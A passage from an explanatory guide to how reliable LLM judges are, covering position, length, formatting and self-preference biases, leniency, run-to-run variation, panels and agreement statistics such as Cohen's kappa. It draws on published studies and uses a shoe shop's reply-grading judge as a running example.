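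| Judge | One order | Both orders, tie if they disagree | One order, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

The losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama are too large to be chance, but they come largely from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a correct winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. A judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other gets no credit, although it would have been right half the time with a single randomly chosen order. If a tie earned half a point, the two-order score would be close to the judge's average accuracy over the two orders. The rule is still useful when a team can act on a tie, for example by having a person review the pair.

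Randomising the order takes only one call per pair. It cancels the bias in the total over many comparisons but doesn't correct individual verdicts. The shoe shop's faithfulness judge avoids this bias because it grades one reply at a time.

### Longer answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

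Newer tests give different results on how much length matters, mainly because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless string of padding, which swayed Qwen3-1.7B 55% of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13%. Soumik used 50 pairs of answers in which one was the other expanded to nearly three times its length with no new facts. The score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Claude's result is a net difference of only six pairs, so its apparent preference for short answers could be chance. All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so they weren't ignoring content.

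By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length effect in 21 judges, but it correlated their verdicts with the difference in length between ordinary MT-Bench answers. Such a correlation can be close to zero even if the judge has a strong length bias. Suppose one answer is clearly better in 90% of pairs, the judge always picks it, and it is the longer one half the time. In the other 10%, the answers are equally good and the judge picks the longer one 80% of the time. The longer answer then wins 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% of the time.

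Correlations can also suggest a bias where there is none. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places out of eight, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote it. But a longer medical answer may cover more of what the doctor needs, and completeness was one of the grading criteria.

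Padding tests hold the content nearly constant, so they are better evidence of whether extra words alone can win. They show that some judges reward padding and others don't. None of Soumik's remedies reduced the preference in every judge. AlpacaEval 2, a public ranking of chatbots, offers a statistical adjustment for length, but it corrects only the overall win rate, not individual verdicts.

The shop can run its own padding test by taking replies that the returns manager has failed, adding two polite sentences to each, and checking whether the judge now passes any of them.

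Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. A team that isn't grading formatting can avoid more of the problem by removing the markdown before judging than by asking for reasoning.

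### A judge's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it or a related model wrote. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. They couldn't tell whether the higher rates were due to bias, because they had little data and couldn't rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

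Ansari and colleagues got around this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Each of their eight judges ranked all eight answers to a question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, they calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means the judge placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges had positive results. This table shows five of them, with the share of comparisons in which each judge ranked its own answer above a rival's.

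| Judge | Self-preference (places) | Own answer ranked above a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Win rates alone would be a misleading measure of self-preference. The Qwen judges appear to have little of it because their answers were the weakest, yet they ranked those answers higher than the other judges did. Opus ranked its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges also rated them best, with an average rank of about 2, so its self-preference could not have been much more than one rank.

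Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which judges were most accurate. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because they gave them an average rank of about 3.4, and the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5.

Removing the rubric left the effect almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. Showing the models' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent the effect, and the judges were probably responding to something in the text.

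Awuni and colleagues found evidence that judges may favor text from related models because it resembles what they would have produced themselves. In their experiment, no judge graded its own text, but some graded text from a model of the same family. For the same candidate, a judge from the same family gave 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges did. It also assigned each token about twice the probability on average, which means the text was more predictable to it. Controlling for this difference in predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

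Another experiment tested for self-preference when judges had no writing style to recognise. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then grade their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. But the average effect was only 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the harshness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The judges therefore showed no general preference for their own choices.

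But the judges scored the same choices about 0.4 points higher when the label was "your own selection" than when it was "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Naming models had little effect in the medical study, perhaps because a judge given a list of product names doesn't connect one of them with itself.

Teams should therefore leave authorship out of the judge's prompt and, when comparing models from different companies, use a judge unrelated to any of them. If the shop compares two prompts for the same model, the bias should affect both sets of replies about equally. The bias becomes a problem when the shop considers switching its assistant to the model it uses as a judge.

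### Passing too much

A lenient judge passes answers that people would fail, which lowers its specificity. The example judge is lenient, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9.

*OSReward* (2026) found that judges deciding whether an AI agent had completed a computer task wrongly accepted tasks three times as often as they wrongly rejected them. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. These ratios depend partly on the share of unfinished tasks in the test set, because only unfinished tasks can be wrongly accepted. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on Arabic language and culture. Four were too lenient, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, was about one percentage point too strict.

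Not all judges are lenient. The three inexpensive judges that graded English learners' essays were too harsh, and in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored its own reports slightly lower than people did. Among the 12 models in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), those whose own answers ranked higher tended to grade more strictly.

Comparing judges with one another can hide leniency they share. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 points lower than the other judges did, which made it seem too harsh. But its scores were only 0.01 points lower than those of 26 human experts, and the gap with the other judges arose because they were too generous.

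Some judges are also more lenient than others. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave higher average scores than the other four judges on every part of the rubric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that differences in leniency affected absolute essay scores, but correcting for them didn't reliably change which judges agreed most with people.

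Worked examples in the prompt can make some judges stricter. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) added four examples to a task in which judges check edited charts. Specificity, the share of bad edits that a judge fails, rose from 64% to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 70% to 83% for GPT-5.2, but stayed at about 32% for LLaVA-Critic-R1, a model trained to grade. Specificity would also rise if a judge failed more edits of every quality, so a team that adds examples has to check that sensitivity, the share of good edits passed, hasn't fallen by as much.

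### Asking the same question again

Test-retest reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it grades the same items again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that question. About 30% of questions had no flips, while one had a flip rate of 56%, which is possible because ties counted as a third outcome. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the flips reflect both chance and position bias. The paired answers were also chosen to be similar in quality, so verdicts should be more stable on easier comparisons.

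One way to reduce this variation is to set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. In Yagubyan's test, this reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably occurs because servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks. This option is also becoming unavailable. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) had to run GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at their default settings because neither accepts a temperature.

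The table shows how often verdicts changed when researchers ran a judge twice. These rates aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's, which measure how often one run differs from the majority verdict, because two runs can disagree with each other up to twice as often.

| Judge | Task | Changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | better of two answers | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | better of two answers | 3.6% |
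| Gemini 2.5 Pro | better of two answers | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | better of two answers | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | win, tie or loss, combining both orders | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | scores on whether documents are current | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | scores on whether documents are current | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | scores on whether documents are current | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | levels on a rubric | 13.4% |

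The first four rows come from Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which used a temperature of zero, a fixed model version and a fixed answer order. Haiku's low rate doesn't show that it's a good judge, since a judge that always picks the second answer would never change its verdict. The document scores come from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which also changed the request format between most of the runs. The figure for Luna, the newest judge in the table, comes from a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch with only 82 judgments, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 22%. They also ran the decision model Jev five times on one set of pass-or-fail judgments. About 3% of the judgments changed at least once, all where Jev's probability of a pass was close to 50%.

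The 21.2% figure for GPT-4.1 comes from *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), which compared two models' answers to 500 prompts. Each outcome combined two verdicts on a five-level scale, so a small change in either could turn a win into a tie. The overall score moved by only about one point between runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Changes were most common where the judge had no clear preference, affecting 43% of ties and about 5% of the most decisive verdicts.

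Yorke also had GPT-4.1 return a verdict with no reasoning. Only 5.6% of outcomes then changed between runs, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The judge became more consistent partly because it chose a winner less often. This version also dropped the instructions to check for errors and write a reference answer, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

For the shop, a change in 5% of verdicts would affect 10 of its 200 test replies. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the pass rate would typically move by about 1.6 percentage points with no change in the assistant, about half the three-point drop the shop was trying to detect. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar problem when it scored faithfulness and other qualities ten times with GPT-4o mini. The variation was small compared with the gap between good and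 bad models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces run-to-run variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-run majority 87% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three runs and reaching 95% took 11, although about half the questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which can be wrong. If a judge misreads "30 working days" as "30 days" every time, taking the majority won't correct the error.

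### Why panels help less than expected

A panel of different judges should be more accurate than a single judge because the others can outvote one judge's mistake, but judges often make mistakes on the same answers, which reduces the benefit. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Yang and colleagues use a beta-binomial model to account for this. It gives each item its own probability q that a judge will be right, so on an easy item nearly every judge is right and on a deceptive one nearly every judge is wrong. For judges with average accuracy p and error correlation ρ, q follows a beta distribution with

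α = ps, β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, s is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. The five votes then come out very differently:

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All five judges right | 32.8% | 61.3% |
| Four right | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Three right | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 82.1% |
| All five wrong | 0.03% | 5.9% |

The panel gains two percentage points over a single judge and costs five times as much. At a correlation of 0.7, it would gain less than one point.

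In the audit, Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar and found correlations between its votes of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Using five votes instead of one raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The beta-binomial predictions were typically within one percentage point of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine points. The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because they estimated the correlations from the same votes. Panels that mixed different models were also less accurate than independent votes would have been.

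Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a faithfulness judge does with each statement. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

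effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The result can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges of this kind a team adds. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Methods that gave more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

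This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because a team can't know which judge is best until it has labels. The items also deliberately included many that people disagreed on, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A panel can still protect a team from picking a bad judge, and one that balances model families can reduce self-preference in a comparison between companies. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes.

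Having judges debate each other does not clearly improve their verdicts. When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B debate GLM-5.1 on LLMBar, the pair reached 89.7% accuracy, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%.

A panel also can't remove a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes this point about both panels and order-swapping. In its tests, the correlation between a model's reply length and its rated wordiness was 0.87 for judges and 0.44 for people. Agreement among the judges would not have revealed this difference. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

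## Checking a judge against human labels

A judge can repeat its own verdicts and agree with other judges while being wrong, so the shoe shop has to compare its judge's verdicts with human labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of replies in a calibration set on which the judge and the human labels match, but it can be very misleading.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can favor a useless judge when most replies are acceptable. If 95 of every 100 replies are acceptable, a judge that passes everything agrees with staff 95% of the time, though it catches no bad replies. The example judge catches 70% of the bad replies but wrongly fails 10% of the good ones, so it agrees only 89% of the time.

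Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. To find pₑ, imagine that each rater keeps the same pass rate but hands out passes without looking at the replies. If staff pass a share a of replies and the judge passes a share b, both pass a reply with probability ab and both fail it with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so

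pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The denominator, 1 − pₑ, is the most that a judge could gain over chance, and kappa is the fraction of that gain it achieves. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1, and a judge that does no better than chance has a kappa of 0. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance, as the two labellers at Nova Escola did.

For the judge that passes everything, a is 0.95 and b is 1. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0/0.05, or 0.

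| Judge | Acceptable replies | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Example judge | 95% | 89% | 83% | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| Example judge | 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Kappa ranks the two judges correctly. But the example judge's kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.60 when the mix of replies changes, even though its error rates stay the same. This makes kappas from different sets of replies hard to compare.

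Kappa is useless when every correct label is the same. RewardBench is a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and its standard loading program always puts the better answer first. Every correct label is then "first", so observed and chance agreement are equal and even an excellent judge gets a kappa of 0. *Reliability without Validity* had to randomise the order before using the data. A calibration set with almost no bad replies has a similar problem, which is one reason to deliberately include plenty of them.

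Kappa also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, and lenient judges are common. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that 14 models tested as feedback checkers all recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time, but too often accepted invalid feedback. A model's Elo rating, a score based on its wins against other models, didn't predict how well it caught invalid feedback. The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity next to kappa.

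### The 2023 comparison with GPT-4

An early result did much to make judges respectable. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with them more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. These are the figures for the first answer in each conversation:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
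|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

With these chance rates, GPT-4's kappa is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. Zheng and colleagues also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when they swapped the order of the answers, so the 85% excludes cases where position bias decided the winner.

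Agreement also rose with the difference between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. A team comparing two versions of one assistant can expect agreement closer to 70%.

When people disagreed with GPT-4's choice, the researchers showed them its judgment. People called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the disagreements were therefore not clear errors by the judge, although people may defer to a confident explanation.

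### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison since then is *Reliability without Validity*, published in June 2026. It covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments, on three sets of answer pairs:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons that people labelled by preference.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled by objective correctness, on subjects such as mathematics and coding.
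- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. The table shows some of the judges, with their ranks out of 21 in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
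| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44 (13) | 0.63 (8) | 0.89 (2) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B moved by 15. These shifts overstate the change because the MT-Bench ranks mean little. The judges in 5th to 17th place are within 3.5 points of one another, and with 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a margin of error of about three points. The differences on JudgeBench are much larger. Llama agreed with the correct labels on only 66% of those pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

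One reason the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench is that people disagree about some of the preferences the judges are supposed to match. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that, on a sample of MT-Bench comparisons labelled by several experts, two experts agreed 66% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.49. Most of the 21 judges come close to that level of agreement, so MT-Bench can't show which of them is best at spotting an error. JudgeBench can, because one answer in each pair is wrong.

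The researchers switched off built-in reasoning, or cut it to a minimum, in most of the models that have it, to get comparable conditions and complete verdicts. But on JudgeBench a judge often has to solve the problem before it can tell which answer is right, so models such as GPT-5.4 may score higher with reasoning on.

### Where the 39-point gap comes from

The study's headline claim is that raw agreement overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The paper explains that with three balanced verdicts (A, B or tie), chance agreement is about one third, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. That arithmetic is wrong:

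κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

The two figures probably cover different comparisons. The paper defines raw agreement over only the comparisons in which a person picked a winner, which excludes ties. It doesn't say whether kappa also excludes them, but its appendix lists the MT-Bench verdicts as A, B or tie, and the results make sense if kappa includes all three.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, people choose A 40 times, B 40 times and a tie 20 times. The judge never declares a tie. It agrees with people on 34 of the 40 A's and 34 of the 40 B's, and it chooses A for half of the ties and B for the other half.

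| | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 68/80 = 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties counted | 68/100 = 68% | 40% | 0.47 |

The 85% in the first row is 38 points higher than the 0.47 in the second, almost exactly the study's average gap. Within either row, the gap is between 15 and 21 points.

The other two benchmarks support this explanation, because their labels contain no ties. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is raw agreement, so kappa should be 1 − pₒ lower than raw agreement.

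| | Average raw agreement | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |

The formula accounts for nearly all of the gap on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench. Other results also suggest that the judges' agreement on MT-Bench would be between 60% and 70% if ties counted. Zheng and colleagues measured 66% for GPT-4. Soumik reports 71.0% agreement with a kappa of 0.549 for the best configuration he tested, which implies chance agreement of 36%.

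Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although the paper argues that they raise it. Two raters who each pass 95% of replies would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, compared with 50% if each passed half.

Roughly half of the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement on MT-Bench comes from dropping the ties, so the study doesn't show that chance alone inflates agreement by 34 to 41 points. Its advice to lead with a chance-corrected figure is still sound, provided that a team calculates both figures on the same items and reports how it handled ties.

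### Judges that are consistent and wrong

The study's finding on repeatability doesn't depend on how it handled ties. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for test-retest reliability on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Yet when it saw each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, and one position won 62.5% of the time. Both judges repeatedly favored one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, had almost no such preference.

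Most judges were more affected by the order of the answers when the material was harder. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 8% to 25%, while the shares for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from about 4% to 2%.

The researchers turn these results into a minimum protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge:

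1. Report Cohen's kappa, or the related Krippendorff's alpha, alongside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders and report how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature zero, with stored responses switched off so that each verdict is new.
4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
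5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 (a win rate between 40% and 60%) before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol suits a team choosing a general-purpose judge for comparing answers. The shop's judge grades one reply at a time, so the second and fifth steps don't apply to it. More importantly, none of the steps uses labels from the team's own product. If a judge can rank 5th on one benchmark and 20th on another, neither rank is much help in predicting how well it will grade replies about a returns policy.

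A smaller test shows that a consistent judge can still fail badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small GPT-2 model write 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two open models, run locally, each scored it three times using a detailed rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97% | 92% |
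| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Lowering every Llama score by 23 points would fix its average, but the judge would still rank the answers badly. On mathematics questions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with human labels, while Qwen's had 0.51. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either had with human labels. Comparing the judges with each other would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

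The nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, so human disagreement doesn't explain the judges' results. That is remarkably high for ratings of quality, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously good or bad. The judges are small models from 2024, so their scores don't show how well a current model would judge. Still, a team that checked only for consistency would have chosen Llama, which was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one.

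### When both verdicts are defensible

These comparisons treat the human label as the right answer, but sometimes a careful person could defend more than one label. Suppose a store's policy says returned boots must be "unworn", and the assistant writes, "Keep the boots clean and you can return them within 30 days." A staff member might think it reasonable either to pass the reply as a loose paraphrase or to fail it because a customer could wear the boots indoors and still keep them clean.

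Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which raters are sure of their answers but give different ones. Most labelling tasks hide it by making raters choose one option, and people and judge models may resolve the same doubt differently.

This can make the better judge look worse. Suppose staff consider 80 of 100 replies clear and the other 20 defensible either way. When they have to choose, they fail all 20 to be safe. (The numbers are invented.)

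| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 clear replies | all correct | 10 wrong |
| The 20 borderline replies | sees both sides, chooses "pass" | fails them all |
| Raw agreement with staff | 80% | 90% |

Judge B has higher raw agreement with the staff's labels, but judge A interprets every reply as staff do and needs only an instruction to fail borderline cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices, however many are collected, can't show how many raters would have accepted both options unless raters are told what to do when both apply.

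They then tested eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the relevance, factual consistency and toxicity of a text. They ran each model ten times per item, sometimes asking for one rating and sometimes for every rating that could reasonably apply. The judges resolved doubtful cases very differently. When rating whether a summary was fluent, a judge that chose "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

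On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's forced choices. But when filtering content, its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than those of Mistral Small, which had ranked seventh of eight. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports a maximum loss of 31% from choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices.

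These losses are partly simulated because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating, and they used the range they had measured in the judges. The experiments show that forced choices can lead a team to choose the wrong judge, but not how often this happens in practice.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend settling doubtful cases in the instructions wherever possible, as the returns manager did when she ruled that approximate deadlines fail. A team can also add a "maybe" option for raters to use whenever both verdicts are reasonable. If neither works, it can ask people to mark every rating they would accept, although this takes more effort. A team that already has forced-choice labels can have people rate about 100 items both ways and use the results to adjust the comparison. This worked almost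 as well as collecting full sets of ratings. If that isn't possible, the team should compare the spread of people's ratings with the spread of the judge's ratings over repeated runs, instead of comparing one label from each.

### Could the judge replace one of the annotators?

No particular value of kappa makes a judge good enough. A kappa of 0.49 would be poor on JudgeBench, but on MT-Bench it is as high as the experts' agreement with each other. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test (alt-test) doesn't require a threshold for agreement. It tests whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does.

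The test needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label 100 replies, and the judge labels them too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set Ana's labels aside. For each reply, compare how well Ana and the judge match Ben and Carla.
2. Count the share of replies on which the judge does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the judge. A draw counts for both.
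3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, for the time and money the judge saves. If it is, the judge wins against Ana.
4. Repeat for Ben and Carla, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana and the judge draw on 70 replies, the judge does better on 12 and Ana does better on 18. The judge's share is 82% and Ana's is 88%, so the judge is six points behind. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, whose labels cost less to replace. The test statistic is

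t = (0.06 − ε) / (s / √100)

where s, the standard deviation of the differences, is 0.55. With ε at 0.2, t is −2.6, so the judge wins. With ε at 0.1, t is −0.7 and it doesn't. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than every person it might replace, and the result depends on how much accuracy the team will give up to save labour.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. These are the results for the five tasks in which annotators chose among categories, using a plain prompt:

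| Task | Agreement between two people | GPT-4o's match with the majority | Models that passed, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 33% | 38% | 2 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 69% | 63% | 2 |
| Better of two chats (MT-Bench) | 66% | 68% | 0 |
| Framing of climate articles | 79% | 80% | 5 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 86% | 90% | 5 |

GPT-4o passed on word relations although it matched the majority only 38% of the time, because the crowdworkers hardly agreed with one another either. Passing therefore shows only that GPT-4o was no worse than another crowdworker, and its labels may still have been poor.

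On MT-Bench it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed the test, despite the larger allowance for experts. This may not contradict the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people as often as they agreed with one another, because the sample had only 120 comparisons, and when annotators often disagree, it is hard to show with this test that anyone represents them well. Failing means that the evidence doesn't justify replacing human annotators with the judge, not that the judge is worse than a person.

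MT-Bench was the only one of the ten datasets on which no model passed with any prompt. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped most judges. On summary ratings, the examples raised the share of annotators that GPT-4o mini beat from zero with a plain prompt to an average of 77%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases, and combining several judges did no better than adding examples.

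The standard alt-test can approve a judge that passes every reply, which is a serious weakness for the shop. Suppose 95 of the 100 replies are acceptable and the three staff members agree on all 100. Such a judge ties with each staff member on 95 replies and loses on five. It is only five points behind, so the test approves it at ε = 0.2 and even at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which the shop would need unless it added more bad replies to the set. They also describe a version for comparing a judge with a single expert, such as the returns manager.

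The original test also requires everyone to label the same items, but many teams split the work. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one human label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed labels agree with each other about as well as the all-human labels do. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed roughly half of the real-world tests, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

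### Google's audit guidance

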